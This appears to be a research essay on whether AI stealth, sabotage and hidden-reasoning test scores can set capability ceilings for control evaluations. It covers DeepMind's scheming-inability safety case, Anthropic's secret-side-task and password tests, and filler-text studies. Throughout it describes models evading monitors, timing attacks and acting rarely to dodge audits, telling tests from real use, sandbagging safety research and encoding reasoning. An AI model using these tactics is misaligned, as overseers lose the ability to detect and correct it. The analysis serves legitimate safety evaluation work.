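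They considered only two of the five stealth tests, covering tracks and classifier evasion, meaningful evidence for DeepMind's claim. They excluded strategic rule breaking because poor results could come from bad planning. They counted decision sabotage and the oversight pattern as weak evidence against the claim, since models did well on both. They counted the eleven situational-awareness tests as about three, because nine of them depend on whether the model realises that it must change a configuration file.

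These criticisms are part of a counter-case, a six-part argument that the evaluations do not justify the conclusion drawn from them. The reviewers think any one part would be enough if it were strong. They object that both sets of tests are narrow and that DeepMind did nothing to rule out sandbagging. They also say that the situational-awareness tests measure what a model does, so a model that noticed an obstacle and did nothing about it would look the same as one that never noticed. Phuong and colleagues have some evidence on this last point. When they told the models about the relevant settings, success rates rose dramatically, which suggests that the models had lacked the information, not the ability to act on it. This is not conclusive, since telling a model about a setting may also encourage it to change the setting.

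The remaining objections apply to almost any safety case built on tests. Industries whose products can cause severe harm typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no amount of external testing can establish for a conventional system, let alone an AI model. By the 3/n rule, it would take three billion attempts without a failure. The reviewers add that DeepMind never argued that behavioural tests are sufficient by themselves, whereas older industries combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and checks on the development process.

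This is a serious problem for a claim that a model cannot cause severe harm. It matters much less for a capability ceiling, because comparing a new model's score with the stand-in's doesn't require one-in-a-billion certainty about either model.

The reviewers also disputed the assumption that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither case involved concealment. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents, which DeepMind's argument about scheming was not meant to cover. But they show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through, and a scheming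 model might need only one such change to cause severe harm.

DeepMind clarified its main claim for the reviewers before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* marks about half of the reviewers' detailed objections as ones DeepMind's own paper had already noted, including the small human samples and the possibility that AI agents act too fast for people to intervene. DeepMind maintained that these objections mattered but that its safety case would hold for the near future.

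### Dropping the claim of inability

Two of the reviewers then worked on a second project, which tried to use DeepMind's safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes a hypothetical robotics company that wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The company's robots work alongside people, so flawed code could injure someone. Its safety team hopes to build on DeepMind's conclusion, as a car maker builds on the safety documents for a part it buys from a supplier.

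DeepMind's inability argument did not work for the robotics company. It concerned harms that the reviewers put at more than $1 billion, while the company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. More importantly, it assumed the oversight inside Google, and a customer gets the model without Google's reviewers and monitors. Barrett and colleagues conclude that what DeepMind called an inability case was in effect a control case. They built new controls for the company and kept the inability claim only as extra reassurance. They then saw a "strong case" for removing that claim altogether and planned to do so in the next version.

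Several objections that would defeat an argument based on inability alone mattered less once the company relied mainly on its controls. Barrett and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models anyway, and cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in a 2026 incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Their exercise is a worked example with a fictional company, and its authors overlap with the earlier review's, so it isn't a second independent assessment.

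They would still keep the tests. They want AI developers to publish capability results in a form that customers can use to decide how strong an attacker their own controls must withstand. Each result would apply to one identified configuration of the model. This is very close to a capability ceiling but covers fewer models. In their example, even a move from Gemini 2.5 to a hypothetical Gemini 2.6 means checking the case again before the agent can return to work.

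### Anthropic's secret side tasks

Anthropic has run the same kinds of stealth test on several generations of its models, which makes its results more useful for comparing successive models. Its main test, SHADE-Arena, pairs a long ordinary task with a harmful side task. The model is told to complete both without looking suspicious to a monitor. A run counts as an undetected success only if the model finishes the side task and the monitor does not flag the run.

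According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment, undetected success with long reasoning rose from about 0 percent in earlier models to about 3.8 percent in Mythos Preview. The model's system card, published the same day, gives slightly different figures of roughly 4 to 5 percent for Mythos Preview, 0 to 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and below 1 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two documents may average over different amounts of reasoning, which greatly affects the scores. When the models reasoned briefly, Mythos Preview had only a modest lead. With the most reasoning, Opus 4.6 fell to zero because the monitor had more of its reasoning to read.

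A ceiling based on SHADE-Arena would therefore have to specify how much the model reasons and which monitor is used. Anthropic had also just replaced its Claude Sonnet 4 monitor with one based on Opus 4.6. A score from before the change cannot serve as a ceiling for a model tested after it unless someone reruns the stand-in with the new monitor, since the newer model could score lower just because the monitor had improved.

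Anthropic tested whether better prompting would raise Mythos Preview's score and found no significant difference. A version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly worse than the normal one. The normal model refused some tasks, but no model had ever succeeded undetected on those, so the refusals probably didn't lower its score. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for the test, and says that such training might have revealed a substantially higher ability.

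The second test, Minimal-LinuxBench, uses high-stakes software work that Anthropic considers closer to how its staff use the models. It is a cut-down version of a set of tasks built by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control. Anthropic sampled 200 of the 1,948 pairs of main and side tasks. Mythos Preview completed the side task in 69 of them when it worked without extended reasoning. Its rate of undetected success was slightly above or slightly below that of Opus 4.6, depending on the setting. Anthropic took this as evidence against a very large increase in stealth, but the margins of error were too wide to support a more precise conclusion. In 200 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 4 percent would usually score between 1 and 7 percent by chance.

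Anthropic repeated all the tests on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. In a close reading of the system card, the company Digital Applied (2026) reports that Mythos 5 never succeeded undetected on Minimal-LinuxBench when a monitor read its chain of thought, but succeeded undetected in 9.2 percent of runs in a variant of the test. If those figures are right, the model could be below or well above a 4 percent ceiling on the same tasks, depending on the setting.

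Anthropic reported no new concerning alignment properties in Claude Opus 5, released in July, and judged it no more capable overall than Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. These findings would not be enough to place Opus 5 below a ceiling, because overall capability is not a reliable guide to stealth. In September, Anthropic described its new flagship, Mythos 5.1, as among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks and at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. If it scored higher than Mythos Preview, a ceiling set in April at Mythos Preview's level would have excluded Mythos 5.1 within about five months.

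### Choosing when to act

In the standard versions of these tests, the model is instructed to attempt every side task. A hostile model in real use could pass up most opportunities, so Anthropic also told Mythos Preview to act only when confident of success. The company used the version of the model that did best on the tests and refined the prompts by hand.

With the most restrictive prompt, Mythos Preview attempted a single SHADE-Arena task and succeeded undetected in about 35 percent of attempts. On Minimal-LinuxBench, the model also attempted fewer tasks with this prompt, but it chose badly and its success rate per attempt fell. Anthropic suggests that the first result was either a coincidence or a sign that SHADE-Arena makes it easier for a model to judge its chances of success. Coincidence is quite plausible, since the prompts had been tuned on SHADE-Arena and the result depends on one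 task.

The difference between 3.8 and 35 percent would matter a lot if it were real. Suppose every attempt ends in either undetected success or an alarm, and people shut the model down after the first alarm. A model that attacks indiscriminately then has a 3.8 percent chance of succeeding before it is stopped, while one that waits for its best opportunity has a 35 percent chance. Two models with the same average score could therefore pose very different risks. A control evaluation that required its stand-in to attack in every run would not measure this difference, and would underestimate the risk from a model with good judgement about when to attack.

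A model could also misbehave so rarely that tests would probably miss it, but still many times over a large deployment. Anthropic measured this ability with a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, which the model was supposed to take 1 percent of the time. A perfectly calibrated model would take it about 40 times in 4,000 runs.

| Model | Random string in the prompt | Method for choosing at random supplied | Three harder settings |
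|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 14 | 0 in each |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 22 | 0 in each |
| Mythos Preview | 2 | 18 | 0 in each |

When the models had to devise their own way of acting at random, all of them scored zero. Anthropic therefore doubts that they could act at a chosen low rate under realistic conditions. Using zero as a ceiling has a drawback, because no model can score below it. Comparing a new model with that ceiling can show that it has gained an ability its predecessors lacked, but not which of two models at zero is closer to gaining it.

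### Keeping a secret

In the password test, Anthropic gives the model a secret password and tells it never to reveal the password, even in its own reasoning. Another model then tries to extract the password over a long conversation. Anthropic ran 50 such conversations for each model and recorded the share in which the password was still secret after each turn.

No model was especially robust over a long conversation. Opus 4.6 did best, and Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview did worse, by about the same amount. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did about as well as the other models or slightly better in most situations, and scored lower because of one kind of attack. That weakness limits the model's ability to hide in a real deployment only if investigators there could and would use the same attack on a suspicious model. Otherwise, the lower score makes Mythos Preview look safer than it is.

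A ceiling here would be a curve, because the test records how many secrets are still hidden at each turn. One model might have kept more secrets than another after ten turns but fewer after fifty. The newer model would fall below the ceiling only if its curve stayed below the stand-in's for at least as many turns as a real investigation might last. With only 50 conversations per model, small differences between the curves could easily be due to chance.

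Even a clear difference would be better evidence of whether a hostile model would go undetected in an interview than of whether it would get past a monitor.

### Whether any of these scores could be a ceiling

None of these tests reproduces the events that developers fear. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests do not directly capture the theft of model weights or the undermining of safety research, and that this limits its ability to predict success at those tasks. DeepMind's tests involve emails, customer tickets and a choice between job applicants.

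Evaluators cannot read the probability of harm from a stealth score when the test's tasks differ from the harm in question. A model with 4 percent undetected success on SHADE-Arena may have a much higher or lower rate when it tries to steal weights. But the test can still be used to set a ceiling if models that score higher on it also do more harm in control evaluations, just as an eye chart can screen out unsafe drivers without resembling a road.

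A test of stealth may not predict how well a model would do in the actual deployment. The same prompt improved Mythos Preview's choice of when to act in one test and made it worse in another. When two tests of the same ability disagree, at least one of them must be a poor guide to deployment.

Evaluators could check the order directly by running several models through a stealth test and then using each as the stand-in in the same control evaluation. If the test results were unrelated to harm, four models would have a 1 in 24 chance of coming out in the same order both times, and three models would have a 1 in 6 chance. A handful of models would therefore provide useful evidence. This requires several control evaluations instead of one, though evaluators would not need to repeat them for every later model.

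When most models score between 0 and 5 percent, a few lucky runs can change their order, and if the stand-in scores near zero, a covered model can hardly score lower. Evaluators can spread the scores out by using a weaker monitor or by hiding the model's reasoning from it, as Anthropic does in one version of SHADE-Arena to estimate an upper bound. But they may then be measuring skill at defeating a monitor that nobody uses. Giving partial credit may be better. On DeepMind's test of covering tracks, none of the models with a recorded success rate completed the whole task, but scores for partial progress ranged from 9 to 65 out of 100, which is enough to tell the models apart.

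A ceiling comes from the stand-in's score, so it does not require DeepMind's comparison with humans, which drew much of the criticism. The fact that only five people took the test therefore does not affect the ceiling. The stand-in and the new model do need to be tested against the same monitor, with equally good prompts and the same tools they would have in deployment.

Among tests of acting unnoticed, secret side tasks come closest to meeting these conditions, particularly when they resemble the work in the deployment. Their published scores describe how models did in one company's tests and are not yet ceilings, because no control evaluation has tied a given score to a given level of harm. There is less evidence about choosing a good moment to act, where the main result comes from a single task. Until better tests exist, a developer could assume that every new model has excellent judgement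 and measure harm only on the tasks where the stand-in did best. This would cause many false alarms about safe models, but it would not depend on a ceiling that nobody can yet measure.

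## Tests of subtle sabotage

In subtle sabotage, a model leaves its work visible and hides only why the work is bad, whereas a model acting with stealth hides what it did. If an agent reports that a new safety method doesn't work, for example, a researcher can read every line of the agent's code and still not know whether the agent chose settings it expected to fail.

A model can have one of these abilities without the other. It might never give away a secret but still write a flaw so strange that any reviewer would ask about it. Or it might be very bad at keeping secrets but turn in a poor experiment that nobody questions, because experiments often fail.

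A saboteur can spread the damage by degree, making all its work slightly worse, or by frequency, working honestly almost all the time and doing something seriously harmful once in a while. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic separated these for safety research. It used "diffuse sandbagging" for deliberately poor work spread over many tasks, such as buggy code, needlessly slow experiments and unpromising ideas. Each act is simple, but it takes a great many of them to do serious harm. Targeted sabotage takes only a few acts, such as tampering with a handful of experiments so that they point the wrong way, but each one is difficult. (A model can also underperform on tests of its own abilities, which is a separate problem.)

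### Quality lost at a given rate of detection

Counting successes doesn't work well when damage is a matter of degree, because there is no natural point at which slightly worse work counts as successful sabotage. Evaluators could measure how much a model can lower the quality of its work while a judge, a person or another model, flags no more than a fixed share of it. They would first run the model normally to measure the quality of its honest work. Then they would tell it to do worse without being noticed, at several levels of caution, and have the judge read everything without knowing which work was honest.

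Suppose models X and Y both average 80 points out of 100 on some research tasks when they do their best, and the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of this honest work. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Instruction | Quality X loses | Share of X's work flagged | Quality Y loses | Share of Y's work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage cautiously | 12 points | 10% | 5 points | 10% |
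| Sabotage aggressively | 35 points | 60% | 50 points | 70% |

At a detection rate of 10 percent, X scores 12 and Y scores 5. Y does more damage when it is careless, but X is better at subtle sabotage, so a ceiling set with X as the stand-in would cover Y. It might not cover Y at a detection rate of 70 percent, so the ceiling has to specify the rate. A sensible choice is the highest rate that would not make the developer investigate.

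The same scale also works when X varies how often it sabotages. If X works honestly in 86 percent of jobs and sabotages aggressively in the other 14 percent, the judge still flags about 10 percent of its work, but the average loss is only 4.9 points. Under this judge, X does more than twice as much damage by making all its work a little worse than by sabotaging a few jobs aggressively.

Averages are misleading when most of the harm comes from one job, such as a single corrupted experiment used to decide whether a model is safe to release. For rare acts, it is more useful to count how many go undetected before the judge catches one. If the judge catches each act independently with probability c, the expected count is (1 − c)/c, which is 9 acts at c = 10 percent and 1 act at c = 50 percent.

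### From business decisions to machine-learning research

Early work measured sabotage through its effect on people. *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton et al., 2024) had people make a fictional business decision with help from a Claude model that secretly steered them towards the wrong answer. The harder the model pushed, the more often people chose wrongly and the more suspicious they became. Google DeepMind's later test with job applicants has the same basic form.

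The research-sandbagging test in Anthropic's 2025 report is closer to the work that developers now give models. A version of Opus 4 trained to comply with harmful requests had to deliberately underperform on machine-learning research tasks without being caught by a monitor based on a weaker model. Anthropic recorded the model's performance and how suspicious its work looked, the two quantities needed to calculate the measure above.

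Opus 4 lowered its performance about as much as the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and looked slightly less suspicious, but the difference between the models was within the margin of error. Most of its transcripts were either adequate work or sabotaged so obviously and so often that the monitor could catch the pattern. Because Opus 4 could do a lot of damage only in noticeable ways, its score on the proposed measure would be close to zero at a low rate of detection.

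Anthropic did not want to rely on this result because it had little confidence that the test had brought out the model's full ability. Its staff had adjusted the prompts by hand, mainly to stop Opus 4 from exaggerating. One instruction that had made Sonnet 3.7's sabotage more subtle only reduced the effect of Opus 4's sabotage to almost nothing, so good prompts for one model may be useless for the next. Light training on similar tasks had not helped slightly earlier models much. Anthropic suggested automatically tuning a model's caution so that it achieves as much as it can below a fixed level of suspicion, which would produce almost exactly the score proposed above.

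Poor elicitation is riskier for the new model than for the stand-in. If evaluators underestimate the new model, they could count it as covered by the evaluation even though it is better at sabotage than the stand-in.

Sabotage may also have been harder to hide in the test than it would be in real use. The monitor could see the model's reasoning in some form, and the instructions gave Opus 4 something to reason about. Anthropic warned that when the reason to sandbag and the best way to do it are both obvious from the context, a model might not reason about either, so a monitor that reads its reasoning would find no sign of sandbagging there.

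### Acting rarely

Anthropic used a game to test sabotage by frequency. It told the model how many times it would be called and that overseers would audit 10 percent of the calls. On each call, the model had to answer "safe" or "backdoor", with no memory of earlier calls. The model won if it answered "backdoor" at least once and never on an audited call.

The model can't win this game every time. Suppose it answers "backdoor" at some fixed rate, and let q be the chance that it never does so in an audited call. There are nine times as many unaudited calls, so the chance that it never does so in those is q⁹, and the model wins with probability q(1 − q⁹). This probability is at most about 70 percent, however many calls there are.

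Opus 4 fell far short of that. Without written reasoning, it won 7.2 percent of games with 100 calls and none of the longer games. This was significantly worse than Sonnet 3.7 did without reasoning, perhaps because nothing in training directly rewards this skill. With reasoning, Opus 4 won 35 percent of games with 100 calls and none with 1,000.

In another version, the audited calls contained messages that looked like tests and the rest contained messages from real users. Opus 4 won 75.3 percent of these games with 5,000 calls, and Sonnet 3.7 won 6.3 percent. A model that can't tell the two kinds of message apart can win at most 70 percent, so Opus 4 must have been telling them apart. Anthropic acknowledged that the test messages were easy to recognise. Still, the two versions ranked the two models in opposite orders, so a developer would need a ceiling for each version or a good reason to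 ignore one.

The rare-action test of 2026 had no audits, and models only had to take a harmless action in 1 percent of runs. When the models had only a random string to use, Mythos Preview fell further short of that rate than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

Anthropic read many of the transcripts to find out why Mythos Preview did so badly with the random string. All three models showed what Anthropic calls "yes-aversion", meaning that they began to doubt their own procedure when it required them to act. The two Opus models sometimes acted despite the doubt, but Mythos Preview did so much less often. The score therefore partly measures reluctance, which a different prompt or a little training might remove. A developer who hadn't read the transcripts could have taken the low score as evidence of a lasting inability and placed Mythos Preview well below a ceiling set by Opus 4.5.

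A saboteur also doesn't need to hit exactly 1 percent. A model that aims for 1 percent and manages 0.5 percent does half the harm it intended and is less likely to be caught. Any rate low enough to escape notice and high enough to do damage is dangerous, and the test doesn't directly score whether a model can achieve one. Even the zeros that all three models scored in the harder settings don't rule out such a rate. By the 3/n rule, no actions in 4,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.075 percent, which would be 750 actions in a million jobs.

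### Why the ceiling depends on the judge

If a model lowers the quality of its work by 12 points at a 10 percent detection rate, that result depends on the judge as much as on the model. A better judge would give every model a lower score. The stand-in and the new model therefore need the same judge, just as they need the same monitor in a test of stealth.

A monitor's catch rate also depends on the kind of sabotage. In 2025, Anthropic tested a Sonnet 3.7 monitor on two sets of artificial attacks, using a threshold that flagged about 0.1 percent of real internal work. The monitor caught 50 percent of the first set and 70 percent of the second. By the formula above, a model could commit an average of one undetected act from the first set before being caught, or 0.4 from the second. A different judge might catch a smaller share of the second set than of the first, so changing judges can change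 the models' ranking as well as their scores.

Code is fairly easy to judge because the judge can run it. Much of research is deciding what to try, and no test can immediately show whether a decision was right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance.

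A poor judge can still catch a saboteur if it has enough work to examine. Suppose the rate at which an agent proposes the better of two ideas falls by Δ. If the judge is right with probability a, and its mistakes are random, the measured drop is only (2a − 1)Δ. This is 0.54Δ for a judge that is right 77 percent of the time and 0.2Δ for one that is right 60 percent of the time. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the measured drop, so the weaker judge needs about seven times as many. A judge that is right only 50 percent of the time can't detect the change with any number of comparisons.

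Newer models haven't been better judges. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test in November and found two newer models near chance and one below it. A score below 50 percent could be bad luck, or the model could be recognising the better proposal and picking the other one. A model can't reliably choose the worse proposal without knowing which is better, but on a test of this size, luck is an unlikely explanation only for scores below about 40 percent. Either way, a developer can't assume its judges of research will improve as fast as the models whose research they judge.

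### The same work for different purposes

Evaluators can sometimes test for subtle sabotage without judging individual pieces of work. They give a model the same tasks under two descriptions, one saying the work will help constrain AI models and the other giving an unrelated purpose, and compare the average results. Anthropic proposed this in 2025 and ran small pilots with two later models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but had no version sensitive enough to find subtle sandbagging.

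Part of the difficulty is that small differences take many tasks to detect. If a model completes 60 percent of tasks under one description and 40 percent under the other, about 95 tasks per description would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a drop from 60 to 55 percent with the same reliability would take about 1,500 tasks per description. That may be feasible for short coding tasks, but not for research projects that take days.

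More recent evidence suggests the comparison is worth making. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites results on OpenAI's Astra as a case of models doing worse on evaluations that appear to be about safety than on those that appear to be about capabilities. The models weren't told to do this, so the results can't set a capability ceiling. To test capability, evaluators could instruct a model to underperform only on safety work and measure how large a gap it could create before they noticed.

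Comparing a model's performance across purposes would not detect a model that underperformed equally at everything. Such a model would look less capable than it is, so its developer would probably give it less important work. The bigger problem is finding a fair comparison in real use, because safety research and other research are different tasks and may differ in difficulty.

### Diffuse sandbagging in Anthropic's August 2026 report

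In 2025, Anthropic's main reason for not worrying about diffuse sandbagging was that Opus 4 seemed unlikely to have a tendency to do it. Anthropic rated this reason as strong, its limited dependence on AI for safety research as moderate, and its monitoring and the research-sandbagging test as weak.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* treats diffuse sandbagging separately from other reversible threats. For the others, it argues that a harmful model would try repeatedly, that monitors could see some of the attempts, and that Anthropic would probably detect at least one and respond. Even a small chance of being caught on each attempt adds up over many attempts.

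Diffuse sandbagging is hard to catch, even though the enormous number of acts involved ought to help the defenders. Catching it takes clear evidence of intent, and one mediocre experiment provides almost none. If 10,000 pieces of slightly poor work each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving the model away, the chance of catching it would be under 10 percent. It makes sense, then, that Anthropic makes a separate claim about diffuse sandbagging, which is that catastrophic harm from it "is likely to be mitigated". The argument is roughly that sandbagging alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that people might catch it. It takes up less than a page, compared with about six for the other reversible threats.

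The first part was easier to defend in 2025, when Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard, because people took part in all the critical work. Even that would be a serious loss, since if all safety work took three times as long, a year would produce four months' worth of it while other research continued at its normal speed. The estimate also covers only delay. A model could instead report false conclusions, which Anthropic included in its description of diffuse sandbagging, and a team that believes a false result may stop looking for the right one.

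Anthropic expected to depend more on AI over time, and it has. In its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), published the same August, Claude worked on ten kinds of failure in other models. It searched the literature, proposed methods and trained the models itself, and it improved the benchmark results for all ten without making the models less capable. Those results would have shown if Claude had done nothing, but they might not have revealed a half-hearted effort unless someone knew how much improvement an honest one would have produced.

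People have a fair chance of catching sandbagging when research has a measurable result that they can compare with work by other models or by people. They have a much poorer chance when the product is a research plan or an interpretation, where the best model in *TASTE* did little better than guessing. An agent that did honest work on the benchmarks but consistently recommended the second-best research direction would be hard to tell from one with ordinary bad judgement.

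Anthropic also limits the claim to misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. Diffuse sandbagging has to happen very often, but it could still be confined to one context, such as safety research. A model could behave well everywhere else and hold back whenever its work might lead to tighter control of AI, and the results that Brazilek and Ornament cite are at least a hint of such a pattern. For unknown misalignment that shows up in most situations, Anthropic says only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, and relies mainly on such misalignment being very unlikely.

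Outside scrutiny of this part of the argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. They could examine the reasoning, but they did not run a new test of whether anyone at Anthropic would notice a model holding back.

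A developer that wants to apply a control result to a new model could restrict the result to work whose quality it can measure. The ceiling would then be the most quality the stand-in could remove from that work at the chosen rate of detection. The result would not cover research plans and conclusions that rest on a model's judgement. People would have to check those independently, for instance by having a second team work on the most important questions without seeing the model's answer.

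## Tests of steganography and hidden reasoning

A reviewer who finds a flaw in a model's work often can't tell whether it was deliberate. The model's chain of thought may show whether it was, but only if it contains the relevant reasoning in a form people can read. People often conflate three abilities that would weaken safeguards based on reading text.

A model could write an ordinary-looking report that hides a message for another reader, such as a second agent, a later copy of itself or a person outside the company. It could also hide its reasoning in a chain of thought that seems to be about something else, and use that reasoning a few lines later. Or it could reason inside its network and write nothing about it.

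| Ability | Where the hidden content is | Safeguard it weakens | Would rewriting the text disrupt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden message | Text meant for another reader | Reading messages, reports and shared files | Often |
| Encoded reasoning | The model's own chain of thought | Reading the chain of thought | Often |
| Reasoning without text | Inside the network | Reading the chain of thought | No |

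A monitor that checks commands and file changes can still see what an agent with these abilities does, though it may no longer be able to tell why.

In its April 2026 risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had little confidence that any frontier model's chain of thought is a full and accurate account of its reasoning. It relied on the weaker claim that a model might leave out a secret aim but would struggle to work out a complicated plan without writing any of it down. This is because writing helps a model with problems that take many steps, and a model that leaves a subject out of its chain of thought loses that help on that subject.

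That argument fails if a model can benefit from writing that people can't understand, or if it can reason well enough without writing. These possibilities need separate tests.

### Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase

If a chain of thought carries hidden reasoning in its exact wording, paraphrasing it should keep the plain meaning but remove most of the hidden reasoning. A model that depended on that reasoning should then do worse.

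Anthropic ran a version of this test on Mythos Preview. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased the reasoning in 9,000 maths solutions that an earlier checkpoint of the model had written during training. Anthropic then trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well on an internal maths benchmark, with 16 attempts per question. Anthropic concluded that people could probably understand most of the information the model uses in its reasoning about maths.

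The risk assessment describes this as the model doing no worse when a paraphrase replaces its reasoning, but the test compared two retrained models, which is less direct. If the original reasoning had contained a private code, 9,000 examples might have been too few for the base model to learn it, in which case the two retrained models would have scored alike. The paraphraser was also a Claude model, so it might have preserved patterns that Claude models share. Anthropic used an earlier checkpoint because the test was expensive. Most of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) was already complete by then, though, and Anthropic expected any encoding to emerge gradually.

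The larger problem for a capability ceiling is that the test measures whether a model relies on encoded reasoning in ordinary work, not whether it can encode its reasoning. A model has no reason to hide its thoughts about a maths problem, so a hostile model might reason readably about maths but encode its reasoning about an attack. To measure the ability itself, evaluators would have to instruct or train a model to hide its reasoning on problems it can't solve without writing out intermediate steps. If its answers were right, readers noticed nothing, and paraphrasing the text lowered its accuracy, the text must have carried hidden reasoning. Its accuracy before paraphrasing could then serve as a ceiling.

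Neither Anthropic's June system card for Mythos 5 nor its September card for Mythos 5.1 lists a paraphrase test. This is unfortunate, because Anthropic found the reasoning of Mythos 5 somewhat denser than that of earlier models and harder to interpret, with more jargon. Dense writing makes the results of a paraphrase test harder to interpret, even if nothing is hidden in it. If the paraphraser gets the jargon wrong, it will lose openly stated content too, and that alone could lower performance.

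The June card reports two tests of how readable models' reasoning is. In one, models answer maths and physics questions with only a few known routes to the solution, and a judge checks whether each model that answered correctly wrote down one of those routes. A model that often left them out would be doing important steps without writing them down. Mythos 5 wrote them down about as often as other recent Claude models. This is reassuring about the reasoning behind those answers, but a model could write down the route and also think about something else that it doesn't write down.

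The other test measures how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding a certain word, while it answers hard questions. When the UK AI Security Institute ran it, the success rate was 64 percent for Mythos 5, 78 percent for Mythos Preview and 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September card is inconsistent about Mythos 5.1, placing it slightly above Mythos Preview in one section and not above it in another. Avoiding a word is closer to keeping a secret than to reasoning in code, because the rest of the chain of thought may still be readable.

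### Tasks done without written reasoning

Evaluators can measure how well a model reasons without text by forbidding it to write anything before its answer. They sort problems by how long each takes a skilled person and find the solving time at which the model succeeds on half the problems. They measure this time, called the model's time horizon, with and without a chain of thought.

Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had a much longer horizon for maths with written reasoning than without it, but gave no figures in the public version of its assessment. Suppose the horizons were five hours with written reasoning and five minutes without. The model should then be unable to work out a plan that would take a skilled person an hour unless it wrote some of the reasoning down. A new model with a three-minute horizon without written reasoning would fall below the five-minute limit.

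Anthropic had already included limited opaque reasoning in one of the claims in its February 2026 risk report. A maths result is hard to apply to sabotage, because Anthropic has no broad assessment of which harmful tasks models can do without extended reasoning. It also acknowledges that subtle sandbagging may not take many consecutive steps of thought.

Agents also have other ways to keep track of intermediate results. An agent that runs a command and reads the output has new information for its next step, even if it wrote no reasoning in between. It can complete a long task this way with only a little reasoning at each step, and a test that asks for one answer to a maths problem doesn't measure this ability.

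Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on LinuxArena, in which an agent does a software job on a real Linux machine and also attempts a harmful side task. With extended reasoning off and very little other writing, Mythos 5.1 finished the side task roughly half the time, which no other model in the comparison matched under similar limits. It succeeded undetected more often with extended reasoning off than with it on (about 22 percent versus 13 percent). On SHADE-Arena, the amount of reasoning Anthropic allowed made almost no difference, because the model wrote very little even at the highest setting.

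The UK AI Security Institute similarly found that Mythos 5 could often do both tasks without a chain of thought, though its attacks then tended to be less subtle. A developer can still argue that a long campaign of sabotage would require written planning. That argument is much weaker for single harmful acts like those in LinuxArena, because Mythos 5.1 can already carry them out with almost no written reasoning.

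SHADE-Arena also indicates how much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning. With the best prompts Anthropic found, Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in about 25 percent of attempts when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning, and in 16 to 17 percent when it could. Reading the reasoning therefore prevented only about a third of the successes. For Mythos 5, the rates were at first 14.4 percent without access to the reasoning and almost zero with it. A better prompt then raised the second rate to 9.2 percent, again a reduction of about a third.

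### Giving a model filler text

A more unusual test replaces a model's reasoning with meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and measures whether its answers improve. They can improve because a model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends each one through a fixed stack of layers. Adding tokens before the answer therefore adds computation, even if the tokens are meaningless.

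The extra computation from filler text can help a model do many short calculations at once, but not a long one in which every step needs the previous answer. Signals move up through the model's layers, and a result at the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token. Filler text is the same whatever the problem, so it carries no results back. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview benefits from filler to a limited extent, and that any reasoning it does this way must be almost entirely parallel.

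Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers. After ten worked examples, each model had to answer immediately, either with or without filler before the answer.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
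|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 91.7% | 65.7% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is probably unreliable. Baherwani and colleagues could not insert the filler themselves for that model or GPT-5.5, and they warn that this may have affected which answers counted. Judging by its margin of error, the 91.7 percent score seems to rest on only about 80 of the 1,000 problems. The gains for Opus 4.5 are better evidence, since they are around 10 points on both tasks and well beyond chance.

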